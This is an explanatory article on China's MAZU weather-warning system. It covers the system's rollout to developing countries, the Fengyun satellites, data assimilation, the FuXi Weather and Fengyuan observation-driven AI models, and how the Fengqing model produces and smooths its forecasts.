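# MAZU: China's AI and satellite system for weather warnings

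## What MAZU is and where it came from

MAZU is a weather-warning system that the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), China's national weather service, develops for use in other countries, especially developing ones. CMA launched it in July 2025. It combines data from China's Fengyun weather satellites with forecasts from AI and conventional weather models, and includes software that helps national weather services turn forecasts into warnings. Forecasters abroad either use it through a website or run a version adapted to their country.

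*China’s Sea Goddess Has a New Job* (2026), a news article by Jiang Xinyi published on 6 November by the Shanghai-based site Sixth Tone, briefly describes where the project stood in late 2026. On 1 November, China had handed over equipment for a customised version of MAZU to Sri Lanka's meteorological department. Sri Lanka was one of eight countries with a deployed version, and 58 countries were testing the cloud services. The equipment, a black box about the size of a portable toolbox, will form part of a system to warn of heavy rain, strong winds and cyclones, which should enter service by the end of the year. Jiang cautioned that AI models can be less accurate than conventional methods at predicting record-breaking extremes, because the historical data hold so few examples of them. This limitation matters for MAZU because people need warnings most in extreme weather.

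These statements come from different sources. The only person Jiang quotes is Niu Zeyi, an assistant researcher at the Shanghai Typhoon Institute, who led the development of one of MAZU's forecasting models and so has a stake in the project. The figure of 58 countries and the description of the box come from unnamed Chinese media. The article attributes the caveat to unnamed "experts" in the line under its headline and to unnamed "studies" in its body. Niu is not quoted on record-breaking weather. He told Jiang that the models need adapting to local conditions, and that human forecasters must still weigh observations and AI predictions before the authorities issue a warning.

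### The name and the parts

The letters stand for Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal, and they spell the name of the Chinese goddess who protects sailors. Chen Zhenlin, the head of CMA, explains the choice in *Governance and Artificial Intelligence, the Keys to an Integrated End-to-End Approach* (2025), an article for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate. He writes that the goddess began as a fisherwoman, Lin Moniang, who lived from 960 to 987 and saved mariners through her knowledge of weather and astronomy. The launch slides, *China’s Action on the “Early Warnings for All” Initiative Powered by AI* (Zeng, 2025), put her birth on 23 March, which is also World Meteorological Day, but worshippers celebrate her birthday on the 23rd day of the third lunar month, usually in April or May.

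CMA uses the name for both a programme and a product. In August 2025, Associated Press of Pakistan's *China unveils “MAZU” action plan to strengthen global early warning systems* described MAZU as a "Joint Action" whose mission included training and help with risk assessment. Chen writes of a MAZU International Cooperation Initiative. A country can therefore take part in MAZU by sending forecasters on a course, trying the website, or running the software every day.

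MAZU's software contains several forecasting models. Chen describes a family of AI models called Feng, Chinese for "wind", some for nowcasting, which means forecasting the next few hours, some for the coming days, and some for whole seasons. Niu's institute supplied another. Raed Rafid, the director of Jordan's weather service, told Zhao (2026), in *Upgraded MAZU to enhance forecasting*, that the system has "many models", which his forecasters use together with satellite information. A good score for one model on one kind of weather doesn't show how accurate the others are, so no single figure can express MAZU's accuracy.

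Around the models CMA and its partners have built several products:

- The cloud platform, formally the Cloud-Based Early Warning System, is the website through which foreign forecasters use MAZU's products. People's Daily's *China's MAZU initiative expands global access to AI-powered early warnings* (2026), from the Communist Party's newspaper, calls it the "core carrier" of the whole.
- MAZU-Urban is a warning system for cities. The Shanghai Meteorological Service developed it with the National Meteorological Center, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and other institutions, according to China Daily's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025). It monitors several hazards at once, drafts disaster bulletins, and uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to write safety advice for particular groups of users and answer their questions.
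- The FengYun Satellite AI Box, which CMA released in July 2026, is equipment for the satellite side of the system.
- Customised national versions adapt MAZU to one country's hazards and data. MAZU-Djibouti, for instance, serves a country that lives by its port, and its second version forecasts on a grid of 3 kilometres where the first used 9, according to the China Meteorological Administration's *MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 delivered to the Republic of Djibouti* (2026).

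The box sent to Sri Lanka, which CMA calls the all-in-one box, is a different device from the satellite box. It runs the MAZU platform on site. According to CMA's description in Global Times' *China’s Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026), it combines storage, computing, networking and a display in one unit, and can work alone or connect to the cloud by cable, 5G or satellite. The ability to work alone may be its most important feature for a weather service with an unreliable internet connection.

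### How computers forecast the weather

Conventional forecasting, or numerical weather prediction, begins by describing the atmosphere as a very long list of numbers: the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid around the Earth. Physical laws determine how fast each of these numbers is changing. A supercomputer works out the changes over a short step, adds them to the current values, and repeats the calculation from the new state. If *x* is the state of the atmosphere and *F* the rate of change that physics dictates, each step has roughly the form

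*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ *x*(*t*) + *F*(*x*(*t*)) · Δ*t*

A ten-day forecast calculated in ten-minute steps takes 1,440 steps, each covering millions of grid points. The equations can't represent anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud, so modellers use approximate formulas for its average effect.

An AI weather model replaces the physics with a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters. Its developers give the network a past state of the atmosphere, have it predict the state some hours later, compare the prediction with what happened, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. After many repetitions over decades of weather, the network can predict the next state directly from the present one. Each step is often six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes only 40 steps. Niu told Sixth Tone that these models learn how the atmosphere evolves, much as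 chatbots learn patterns in language.

One AI model can produce a 24-hour global forecast in 1.4 seconds, which Jiang says is about 10,000 times faster than conventional methods. For forecasts 15 to 60 days ahead, AI can cut computing costs to a thousandth. Jiang does not name the models, so it is unclear how fast MAZU itself runs. Niu added that most of the saving comes in routine forecasting. Training the models, building the datasets and maintaining the systems still cost money that many countries in the Global South don't have.

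The past weather data from which these networks learn comes partly from a physical model. Observations don't cover every place and hour of past decades, so researchers fill the gaps with a reanalysis, in which they run a physical model over those decades and continually correct it with the observations that exist. The usual training set is ERA5, a European reanalysis with hourly values from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 31 kilometres. Neural networks can be expected to have trouble with record-breaking weather because they have to extrapolate beyond their examples, whereas the equations of a physics-based model still apply to a storm stronger than any before it.

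Training can also blur a forecast. Developers commonly train a network to minimise the square of the error, which rewards it for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a given situation leads to 20 millimetres of rain half the time and 100 millimetres the other half, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 60 millimetres, even though that amount never falls in that situation. Chen acknowledges this "smoothing effect" in conventional AI models and lists ensemble forecasts with physical constraints among CMA's remedies.

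Both kinds of model need an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasters produce it through data assimilation, which blends new observations with a recent short forecast, weighting each by its reliability. Suppose the short forecast gives 20°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 23°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. The standard formula weights the observation by the forecast's squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors, which is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The best estimate is then 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4°C. Weather centres do this for millions of values together, and most AI models start from the result. A country with few weather stations therefore has a less accurate starting point, whichever kind of model it runs.

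Small errors in the starting state grow as the forecast goes on. To see how much they matter, forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period from slightly different starting states or with slightly different models. If 12 of 50 forecasts give more than 100 millimetres of rain, the estimated chance of that much rain is about 24 per cent, assuming the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty. A deterministic forecast gives a single value without a probability. An AI model can add another forecast to an ensemble in seconds.

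Lead time is how far ahead a forecast or warning comes. MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 has a lead time of three days. Lead times are far shorter for thunderstorms, hail and similar violent weather. Chen reports that across all events in 2023, CMA's public warnings inside China came an average of 43 minutes before the storm was first observed in the region. That figure is for China's dense domestic network, and it doesn't measure how many warnings were false alarms.

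### Early Warnings for All

CMA presents MAZU as China's contribution to a United Nations campaign. On 23 March 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced that early-warning systems should protect every person within five years. A third of the world's people, mainly in the least developed countries and small island states, then had no such protection. The deadline became the end of 2027. WMO (2023) defines a multi-hazard early warning system as an integrated system that warns people of coming dangers and shows how governments, communities and individuals can limit the harm, so a forecast alone does not qualify.

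The campaign, called Early Warnings for All, has four pillars, each under a different organisation, according to the United Nations' *Early Warnings for All*. Chen matches a use of AI in MAZU to each pillar.

| Pillar | Lead organisation | What Chen assigns to AI in MAZU |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster risk knowledge and management | UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) | Risk maps that change with conditions |
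| Observation, monitoring and forecasting | WMO | The Feng models |
| Dissemination of warnings | International Telecommunication Union | Messages adapted to the recipient, the hazard and the warning level |
| Preparedness and response | International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies | Advice to officials on where to send resources |

Much of the right-hand column describes practice in China. For example, the risk maps draw on a national survey of 23 types of disaster that China carried out from 2020 to 2022. A country without such a survey cannot get equivalent maps by installing software. CMA offers to share its survey methods, but this takes longer than installing software.

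UNDRR and WMO published the latest official count on 11 November 2026, in their yearly status report at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. According to a UN News article reprinted by Global Issues as *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026), 136 countries, or 70 per cent, now report having a multi-hazard warning system, 17 more than in March 2025. Governments supply this information themselves. Universal coverage by the end of 2027 would require nearly 60 more countries in under 14 months, several times the recent pace.

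The same report found disaster mortality 6.1 times lower in countries with substantial to comprehensive systems than in those with limited to moderate ones. Some of that gap must reflect wealth, since countries that can afford good warnings can also afford sturdier houses and better hospitals. The shortage of observations is easier to measure. Guterres said at the conference that some European countries have more weather stations that meet global standards than all of Africa.

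Funding is also short. The UN's action plan called for $3.1 billion over five years, and Guterres said about $2 billion had been raised since 2022. The UN's web page gives the target as 50 cents per person per year, but $3.1 billion spread over five years and eight billion people is about 8 cents per person per year.

### From the 2024 plan to the Sri Lanka handover

China formally responded to the UN campaign at the COP29 climate conference in Baku on 12 November 2024, when it announced an Action Plan on Early Warning for Climate Change Adaptation for 2025 to 2027, which CMA published. The plan included three new geostationary weather satellites (satellites that stay above one spot on the Equator) and cloud-based warning systems for African, Asian and Pacific countries, according to Meteorological Technology International's *China issues early warning action plan for 2025-2027*. China also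 offered more than 2,000 short training places and 100 scholarships, according to WMO's *China announces major boost to Early Warnings for All*. The offer was voluntary, because China is a developing country under the UN climate process and has no obligation to help others adapt, according to Dialogue Earth's *China’s extreme weather AI tools can help countries adapt*.

Much of the work was already under way before the name MAZU was introduced. CMA had shown a warning system in Baku, and *China to expand collaboration in meteorological early warning* (Zhao, 2025) reported that Chen spoke of tests abroad in January 2025. CMA had also developed cloud systems with the weather services of Pakistan, Ethiopia and the Solomon Islands. CMA says it had MAZU-Urban on trial in 35 countries and regions from January 2025.

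The launch followed on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Chen donated MAZU-Urban to representatives of Djibouti and Mongolia in the presence of WMO's secretary-general, Celeste Saulo. Djibouti put its system into operation that December. On 22 April 2026, China delivered customised versions to Sri Lanka and Jordan.

Opening that year's conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping pledged to bring MAZU to 30 countries over the next five years. China Daily's *Weather alert system taps tech, folklore* (2026) also reports that Guterres, who attended, said MAZU could be one of the most important instruments for effective international cooperation in protecting people and property. *China’s AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South* (Peng, 2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, lists seven countries where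 the system was already in place: Pakistan, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Jordan, Mongolia, the Solomon Islands and Sri Lanka. The Chinese newspapers' accounts of the pledge do not make clear whether the 30 include these seven.

Nepal came next, after a deadly mudslide at a crossing on its border with China. CMA gave the Nepalese weather service a cloud version to try on 29 August 2026 and a customised one on 22 September. By October, CMA counted eight countries with a deployed system. These already included Sri Lanka, which had received its own version of MAZU in April and received new hardware, the all-in-one box, on 1 November. The box has modules for aviation and shipping as well as for general warnings. On 12 November CMA announced that it had launched the box worldwide, at a forum on cooperation among developing countries during COP31.

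## How satellite data enter the system

Satellites supply most of the weather observations over countries with few ground stations. China's weather satellites are called Fengyun ("wind and cloud"), or FY. Ten were in orbit in May 2026, according to *Space Science Activities in China* (2026), a report by CNCOSPAR, China's national committee for space research. The lead author of the report's Fengyun chapter is Wang Jinsong, the director of CMA's satellite centre, so the chapter's performance claims come from the satellites' operator.

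News reports that MAZU uses satellite data can mean any of three things. Forecasters may look at the images, which requires little more than a receiver and a screen. A data assimilation system may use the measured radiation to set the starting state of a forecast, which usually requires a supercomputer. Some newer AI systems produce forecasts directly from the measurements, without a conventional weather centre.

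### The satellites and their instruments

A geostationary satellite orbits at a height of 35,786 km and can photograph the same side of the planet every few minutes. A polar-orbiting satellite flies at roughly 800 km and passes near both poles while the Earth turns beneath it, so it covers the whole globe but observes most places only about twice a day. With several such satellites in different orbits, China now gets new global observations within 4 hours, down from 12, according to CNCOSPAR.

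| Satellite | Orbit | Status in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FY-4B | Geostationary | In service |
| FY-4C | Geostationary, at 133°E | In testing after its launch in December 2025 |
| FY-2H | Geostationary, at 79°E | In service, with limited access |
| FY-3E | Polar, early morning | In service |
| FY-3F | Polar, morning | In service |
| FY-3H | Polar, afternoon | In testing, to take over from FY-3D |
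| FY-3G | Low and tilted, for measuring rain | In service |

The other three, FY-2G, FY-3D and FY-4A, are older.

The satellites carry two main kinds of instrument. One, an imager, takes pictures in visible and infrared light. The infrared pictures show the temperature of cloud tops by day and night, and very cold tops usually belong to tall storm clouds. FY-4C's imager resolves details of 500 metres in colour and 250 metres in black and white. CNCOSPAR says it scans the whole visible face of the Earth in 10 minutes and selected areas in 1 minute. CASC, the state company that built the satellite, says the full scan takes 5 minutes. The figures differ because operators can shorten the 10-minute scan to 5 minutes, according to WMO's *Satellite* entry for FY-4C.

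A sounder measures temperature and humidity at different heights. At wavelengths that air absorbs strongly, radiation from near the ground never reaches space, so the satellite receives only what the upper air emits. At wavelengths that air absorbs weakly, more of the signal comes from below. Combining measurements at many wavelengths therefore gives information about the whole column of air. The infrared sounder on the newer polar satellites has 3,053 channels. FY-4C's sounder measures at points 8 km apart every hour, compared with 12 km and every two hours on earlier satellites. The polar satellites also carry microwave sounders, which give less vertical detail but work through most cloud.

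FY-4C is to become a primary data source for MAZU, China Daily reports, but its present position doesn't give it a view of all MAZU's users. A geostationary satellite's view ends about 81 degrees around the globe from the point directly beneath it. From 133°E, FY-4C has a good view of the Solomon Islands and a slanted view of Sri Lanka and Pakistan. Djibouti, Ethiopia and Jordan, three of the eight countries with a deployed system, are below its horizon. The older FY-2H can view all three, but WMO's *Satellite* entry for it lists "only limited access" and an expected lifetime to 2026 or later. CMA could improve coverage by moving FY-4C west once testing ends. Until then, these countries depend on other geostationary satellites and on polar satellites, which cover the whole globe.

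Users abroad also depend on decisions in Beijing. On 7 August, the *Announcement on the Adjustment of FY-3D/E/F/H Satellite Data Services* (2026), a two-line notice from CMA's satellite centre (NSMC), warned that data from four polar satellites would arrive later than normal from 10 August. It attributed the delay to a change in operating mode and gave no end date.

### Watching the images

Forecasters can use satellite images without a forecasting model. A forecaster who sees a cloud top cool rapidly over half an hour knows that a thunderstorm is growing, and can follow it towards a town. CNCOSPAR reports that images taken in quick succession by FY-4B show the first signs of such storms 30 to 40 minutes ahead. Forecasters can also compare infrared channels to tell fog from low cloud or to follow a dust storm. Over the open sea, images are often the only way to find the centre of a cyclone.

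Countries can receive Fengyun satellite data without using MAZU. The data go to 139 countries and regions, more than twice the 58 that were testing MAZU's cloud services in late 2026. In an emergency, CMA can point FY-4B's rapid scan at a new area in 15 minutes, down from two hours. Thirty-eight foreign users have registered for CMA's emergency service, which responded to disasters abroad more than 190 times between 2024 and 2026. These figures don't show how often an image changed a warning.

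A satellite image shows only existing weather. To predict rain three days ahead, forecasters need to run a model with numerical data for the whole atmosphere.

### Turning radiation into a starting state

Data assimilation begins with a short forecast, usually for six hours ahead, made from the previous estimate of the atmosphere. Meteorologists call this forecast the background, and the corrected estimate the analysis. In the earlier temperature example, the observation had a weight, *K*, of 0.8. With the same typical errors, a background of 20°C for a town and a thermometer reading of 22°C combine to

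20 + 0.8 × (22 − 20) = 21.6°C

The error variance, which is the square of the typical error, is 4 for the background and 1 for the thermometer. If the two errors are independent and neither source is systematically too warm or too cold, the error variance of the analysis is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. This is lower than the thermometer's, so including the background improves the estimate even though the background is less accurate.

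The same observation can correct the forecast in places without a thermometer. If the forecast is too cold in this town, it is probably too cold in the next valley too. Covariance measures how much the background errors in the two places vary together. Suppose it is 2. The weight for the valley is then 2 / (4 + 1) = 0.4, and its estimated temperature rises by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 degrees. Much of the difficulty of assimilation is in estimating these covariances, which change with the weather.

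Satellites add a complication, because they measure radiation and the model needs temperature, humidity and wind. Many combinations of temperature and humidity can produce the same radiation, so the calculation runs in the opposite direction. From the background, a program works out what the satellite would have measured if the background were right. It then compares the result with the actual measurement and adjusts the background to reduce the difference. In symbols,

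*x*ₐ = *x*_b + *K* · (*y* − *H*(*x*_b))

where *x*_b is the background, *y* the measurement, *H* the calculation that turns a state of the atmosphere into radiation, and *x*ₐ the analysis. In the thermometer example *H* simply returned the temperature. In a global model *x* holds up to a billion numbers, and *K* becomes a table of weights too large to write out, so weather centres find the answer by repeated approximation. A new six-hour forecast from the analysis then becomes the next background.

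Weather centres discard a large part of the data satellites send because of clouds. Infrared sounders can't measure the air beneath clouds, and treating a cold cloud as cold air introduces errors into the analysis. CMA's researchers have recovered some of this data by using the imager on the same satellite to estimate what the sounder would have measured in clear sky. CNCOSPAR reports that the method recovered 37 per cent of partly cloudy views and tripled the usable data from the geostationary sounder.

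Satellites provide 88 per cent of the data that CMA's global physics-based model assimilates, and China's Fengyun satellites provide more than 25 per cent. If both shares refer to the same total, well over half of the model's data come from other countries' satellites through international exchange. The improvement in forecasts is a better measure of the data's value than their volume, since one weather balloon over an empty region can matter more than thousands of overlapping satellite readings. When CMA assimilated soundings that FY-4B took every 15 minutes around two typhoons of 2024, Gaemi and Yagi, errors in their predicted tracks fell by up to 22.5 per cent, though the average reduction must be smaller.

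Because most AI weather models start from such an analysis, they can't begin a forecast until a conventional centre has finished its own work.

### From observations straight to a forecast

Researchers at the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, Fudan University, CMA and other institutions developed FuXi Weather in an early attempt to remove this dependence. *FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that used only satellite data. Its inputs came from five microwave instruments on three polar satellites, one Chinese, one European and one American. It also used radio occultation, in which a satellite measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites such as GPS.

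The system works in a six-hour cycle:

1. A program places the measurements on a global grid with a spacing of 0.25 degrees, about 28 km at the Equator, and marks the cells without data. It uses observations from three hours before the nominal starting time to four hours after it.
2. A neural network combines the measurements with the latest six-hour forecast and produces an analysis. It has learned from examples how to weight each source, and needs neither the formula *H* nor a table of error covariances.
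3. Other networks carry the analysis forward in six-hour steps to day 10. The first step becomes the background for the next cycle.

FuXi Weather therefore still performs data assimilation, but with a neural network in place of the conventional calculation. According to *Preliminary Progress in AI-Driven Data Assimilation*, a poster by a team that included CMA's Wei Han (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the network avoids the repeated approximations and the separate programs for detecting clouds. The background remains important. When Sun's team trained a version without it, useful forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern reached only 8.25 days ahead, compared with 9.5 days for the full system.

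The developers tested FuXi Weather on data from July 2023 to June 2024 and compared it with the usual standard, HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They counted a forecast as useful while its anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6. This score measures how well the predicted departures from normal match the actual ones, and a perfect forecast scores 1. FuXi Weather stayed useful for longer than HRES on 7 of 15 variables and equally long on 6. HRES had smaller errors in the first days. FuXi Weather overtook it after 2 to 3.25 days for humidity and after about 7.5 to 8 days for the pressure pattern. The comparison favoured HRES at the start because the developers judged HRES against its own analysis. The smoothing effect may have helped FuXi Weather late in the forecast.

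The most interesting result for MAZU's users is from central Africa, where FuXi Weather's forecasts of temperature, pressure and low-level wind stayed useful for all ten days, compared with about two days for HRES. This suggests that AI can extract more from satellite data where ground stations are scarce, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Sun and colleagues tested FuXi Weather against ERA5, the reanalysis they had trained it on. Where observations are scarce, ERA5 relies heavily on a physical model, so a forecast can match ERA5 and still be wrong about the weather on the ground. Comparing the forecasts with measurements from African weather stations would be a better test.

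The team also measured how much accuracy the system lost by making its own starting state. At higher levels, FuXi Weather's analysis was about as accurate as a 42-hour forecast that began from ERA5. At around 1.5 km above sea level, it was less accurate than that. A country that replaced ECMWF's analysis with this one would have started each forecast with about as much error as a forecast almost two days old.

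A successor, *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has since closed much of this gap. It added infrared sounders, weather balloons, land stations, ships and buoys, and its network was trained against both real measurements and ERA5. It beat HRES on 91 per cent of the measures examined. In a more direct test, the researchers ran the same forecasting network from ERA5 and from their own analysis, and checked the 12-hour forecasts against stations and balloons. Near the ground, the forecasts from their own analysis were more accurate. Their analysis also had smaller errors than ERA5 or the HRES analysis throughout the lower atmosphere when compared with commercial radio-occultation data that none of the systems had used. Higher up, FuXiWeather2's short forecasts had larger errors than those from HRES, possibly because FuXiWeather2 used fewer observations there.

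CMA launched its own system of this kind, Fengyuan 1.0, on 19 December 2025. Wang Yaqiang, the development team's chief scientist, said that Fengyuan produces global forecasts directly from observations (Zhao, 2025, *China unveils a new AI meteorological model*). Like FuXi Weather, it has one network that combines observations with a background and another that advances the forecast six hours at a time. A full cycle takes about 280 seconds on a single graphics processor.

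The published version of Fengyuan, however, was trained on observations from ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys between 2016 and 2022. Its satellite data consisted of winds that other programs had already derived from cloud movement, rather than raw radiation. Its developers report that it beats ECMWF's physics-based forecast throughout the ten days, and that its forecasts are nearly as accurate when they start from its own analysis as when they start from ERA5. They also acknowledge that accuracy falls after day 5 in regions of active weather, and that the system needs better ways to handle faulty and missing data where observations are sparse.

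The developers used ERA5 to identify and remove outlying observations, which weakens the comparison. A live system can't do this, because ERA5 appears days after the event. The filter may also have removed some correct readings of extreme weather.

There is no public evidence that either system runs in MAZU. China Daily reported that the Shanghai academy behind FuXi Weather helped to build MAZU-Urban, but did not list FuXi Weather among its components. At Fengyuan's launch, officials spoke of promoting AI forecasting in countries in China's Belt and Road Initiative. Zhao does not mention MAZU, and reports that Fengyuan would support daily forecasting only after further tests. CMA's main global AI model, Fengqing, is a separate system.

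### The Satellite AI Box

The MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box, which CMA launched on 17 July 2026, brings satellite data to weather services that have little computing power. Many countries can already obtain the data but lack the bandwidth, computers or specialists to process them, according to Meteorological Technology International. The box combines a receiving system with a computer that runs AI models on site.

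In its announcement on WMO's website, *CMA unveils MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box to boost global early warning* (2026), CMA lists three routes for the data and says that crews can also use the box in the field during emergencies.

- Over the internet, the box downloads data from China. This needs no dish, but it fails with the connection.
- A ground station can receive data directly from a Fengyun satellite. This works only while the satellite is above the horizon, which for a polar satellite means a few minutes at each pass.
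- CMACast, CMA's data broadcast, relays data through a communications satellite to ordinary dishes. A single broadcast serves every receiver within the satellite's coverage area, and the user doesn't have to send anything back.

If the internet fails, a station with a dish can therefore keep receiving and processing images as long as it has electricity. It loses any forecasts and foreign observations that normally come over the internet, unless CMACast carries them too. A box with only an internet connection can still process the data it has already stored, but these soon go out of date. Direct reception also depends on geography. For example, a ground station in Djibouti can't receive FY-4C at the satellite's present position.

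CMA has said little about what the AI infers. According to China Daily's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026), the models combine satellite data with forecast products and local observations to give users weather analyses and forecasts for the area. The satellite centre has published AI methods that estimate rainfall from FY-4B's images and detect cloud at night. These would suit the box, but CMA has not said whether it contains them and has published no tests of its accuracy. There is also no sign that the box performs global data assimilation, so its longer forecasts probably still start from an analysis made elsewhere.

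### What satellites miss

Wind is the largest gap in satellite data. Satellites can track clouds and patches of moisture from one image to the next, but only where these features exist, and their height is uncertain. Radar and microwave instruments estimate surface wind over the sea but not over land. Assimilation can also infer wind from temperature because the Earth's rotation links the two, but this link weakens towards the Equator. At Sri Lanka's latitude, about 7 degrees north, the effect of rotation is less than a fifth as strong as in Beijing, so temperature soundings are much less useful for estimating wind.

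Moisture near the ground is also hard to measure, although it supplies the water for heavy rain. Thick cloud blocks infrared sounders. Microwaves pass through most cloud, but heavy rain and large ice particles scatter them, and over land the ground's own radiation obscures the signal from the lowest air. Radio occultation works in cloud but measures a mixture of quantities. Xu and colleagues give the standard formula for the refractivity *N*, which determines how far the signal bends:

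*N* = 77.6 · *P* / *T* + 373,000 · *e* / *T*²

Here *P* is the air pressure and *e* the pressure of water vapour, both in hectopascals, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. In warm, moist air at 27°C, one extra hectopascal of vapour raises *N* by about as much as 2.5 degrees of cooling, so the measurement alone can't show which change occurred.

Ground stations fill part of this gap. In the earlier example, the thermometer cut the error variance from 4 to 0.8. Suppose the town has no thermometer, and the only observation is a satellite estimate with an error variance of 16. Its weight is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, and the error variance falls only to 3.2. FuXi Weather's results fit this pattern. It performed best relative to HRES where stations were sparse, and was less competitive where HRES used data from many stations.

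Satellites also mostly miss the rain inside a storm, which weather radar observes. A satellite imager observes the top of the cloud, and the heaviest rain may fall some distance from the coldest part of that top. FY-3G carries a radar that measures rain directly, but it covers only a strip beneath its path and soon moves on. A ground radar scans the same area every few minutes, which makes it the main tool for predicting rain over the next hour or two. China had 546 weather radars and more than 76,000 automatic stations in 2024, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024). An AI model built on such a network loses much of its input in a country without one.

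Missing stations also make forecasts harder to check. If nobody measures rain in a valley, a weather service can't tell whether MAZU's rainfall forecasts there are too high, and it can't correct them for local conditions. The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) has begun to address this in Djibouti, where it says the second version of the country's system adds observation equipment. This includes weather-monitoring chips, and China Daily reported in July that CMA expected to complete the installation by the end of 2026.

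## The global AI model, Fengqing

CMA's main AI model for global forecasts is called Fengqing. CMA developed it with Tsinghua University in Beijing, released it in June 2024 and uses it to forecast the weather up to 15 days ahead. Foreign users can see its forecasts on MAZU's cloud platform, next to those of CMA's physics-based global model. When Tropical Cyclone Maila approached Papua New Guinea in April 2026, forecasters there consulted both models for the storm's path, winds and rainfall, according to Liu (2026), in *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?*

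Like most AI weather models, Fengqing starts from an analysis prepared by a weather centre, so any errors in that analysis carry over into its forecasts.

### Sixty steps of six hours

Fengqing represents the atmosphere on a global 0.25-degree grid. CMA's *FengQing*, a guide to running the model, lists five quantities at each of 13 pressure levels: the height of the level, temperature, humidity, the east–west wind and the north–south wind. It lists another four near the surface: sea-level pressure, the temperature at 2 metres and the two components of the wind at 10 metres. That makes 5 × 13 + 4 = 69 numbers for each grid point. The grid has about a million points, so the model uses about 72 million numbers to describe the atmosphere at one moment.

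A forecast proceeds like this:

1. The program loads two states, which in CMA's sample data are six hours apart, at 06:00 and 12:00. A pair of states shows which way the weather is moving.
2. It rescales each quantity by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Otherwise sea-level pressure, at around 100,000 pascals, would swamp humidity, which is at most a few hundredths of a kilogram of water per kilogram of air.
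3. The neural network calculates the state at 18:00.
4. The program drops the state for 06:00, and the network calculates the state at midnight from those for 12:00 and 18:00.

In symbols, each step has the form

*p*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*p*ₙ, *p*ₙ₋₁)

where *p* is a state of the atmosphere, *f* the network and *n* the number of the step. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. From the third step onwards, the network works entirely from its own output.

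*Breakthrough progress and scientific value of artificial intelligence in weather forecasting* (Bi and Dai, 2025) outlines the design of the network. Dai Kan is deputy director of CMA's National Meteorological Centre, which helped to build Fengqing. The network compresses the weather maps into smaller sets of numbers that represent patterns at several scales, calculates how these patterns change, and expands the result into full maps. This lets it process a jet stream thousands of kilometres long and a much smaller storm at different scales.

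The network has 3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 39 years of weather data from CRA, a Chinese reanalysis, whereas most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a European one. Fengqing also learns any systematic errors in CRA.

### The 1.4-second forecast

Bi and Dai report that Fengqing takes 3 minutes to produce a 15-day forecast. That is about 3 seconds per step, or 12 seconds for the four steps in a day. Sixth Tone's figure of 1.4 seconds for a 24-hour global forecast is therefore probably for a different model.

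The most likely candidate is Pangu-Weather, which researchers at the Chinese technology company Huawei published in the journal *Nature* in July 2023. It could complete a seven-day forecast in 10 seconds, more than 10,000 times faster than traditional methods, according to *Chinas Huawei is challenging traditional weather forecasting again* (2024), a reposted news article. That is 1.43 seconds per forecast day, and the factor of 10,000 also matches Sixth Tone's figure. One reason for the speed is that Pangu-Weather includes a network that forecasts 24 hours ahead in a single step, while Fengqing needs four steps.

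The factor of 10,000 probably refers to total computing work rather than waiting time, because a supercomputer spreads its calculation over thousands of processors. A model that took 10,000 times as long as Pangu-Weather would need almost four hours for each day of the forecast and about 39 hours for ten days, but weather centres issue new forecasts several times a day. Bi and Dai say that Pangu-Weather cut the computing time for global forecasts from hours to minutes, which is a much smaller factor.

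The difference between 1.4 and 12 seconds hardly matters to MAZU's users, because neither model can run until the analysis is ready, and that takes far longer. Fengqing's modest hardware requirements are more useful to them. The model needs 26.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end card can provide, so a weather service can download it and run it without a supercomputer.

### Why errors grow and details fade

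To train a network, developers need one number that measures how wrong its forecasts are, called the loss. The usual choice for a deterministic model is a weighted average of squared errors:

*L* = (1/*N*) · Σ *w*ᵢ · (*p*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is a predicted value, *x*ᵢ the value in the reanalysis, *w*ᵢ the weight for that quantity and place, and *N* the number of values. Bi and Dai do not give Fengqing's exact formula, but its forecasts have the weaknesses one would expect from this loss.

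The smoothing effect follows from this formula. If a model predicts the value *p*, its average squared error over the possible outcomes is

variance of the outcomes + (*p* − mean outcome)²

The network can't change the variance, so it minimizes its loss by predicting the mean. When a storm's position is uncertain, the mean is a wide area of moderate rain.

If a storm will drop 80 millimetres of rain on one of four neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely, a forecast that puts all 80 millimetres in one cell is right a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 80 millimetres in two cells, the one where it predicted the storm and the one where the storm hits. Its average total squared error is 0.75 × (80² + 80²) = 9,600. A forecast of 20 millimetres in every cell has a total squared error of 60² + 3 × 20² = 4,800, wherever the storm hits. Training therefore favours the second forecast,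 even though it never predicts the 50 millimetres in 24 hours that count as a rainstorm in China. Storm positions are less certain at longer lead times, so forecasts also become smoother.

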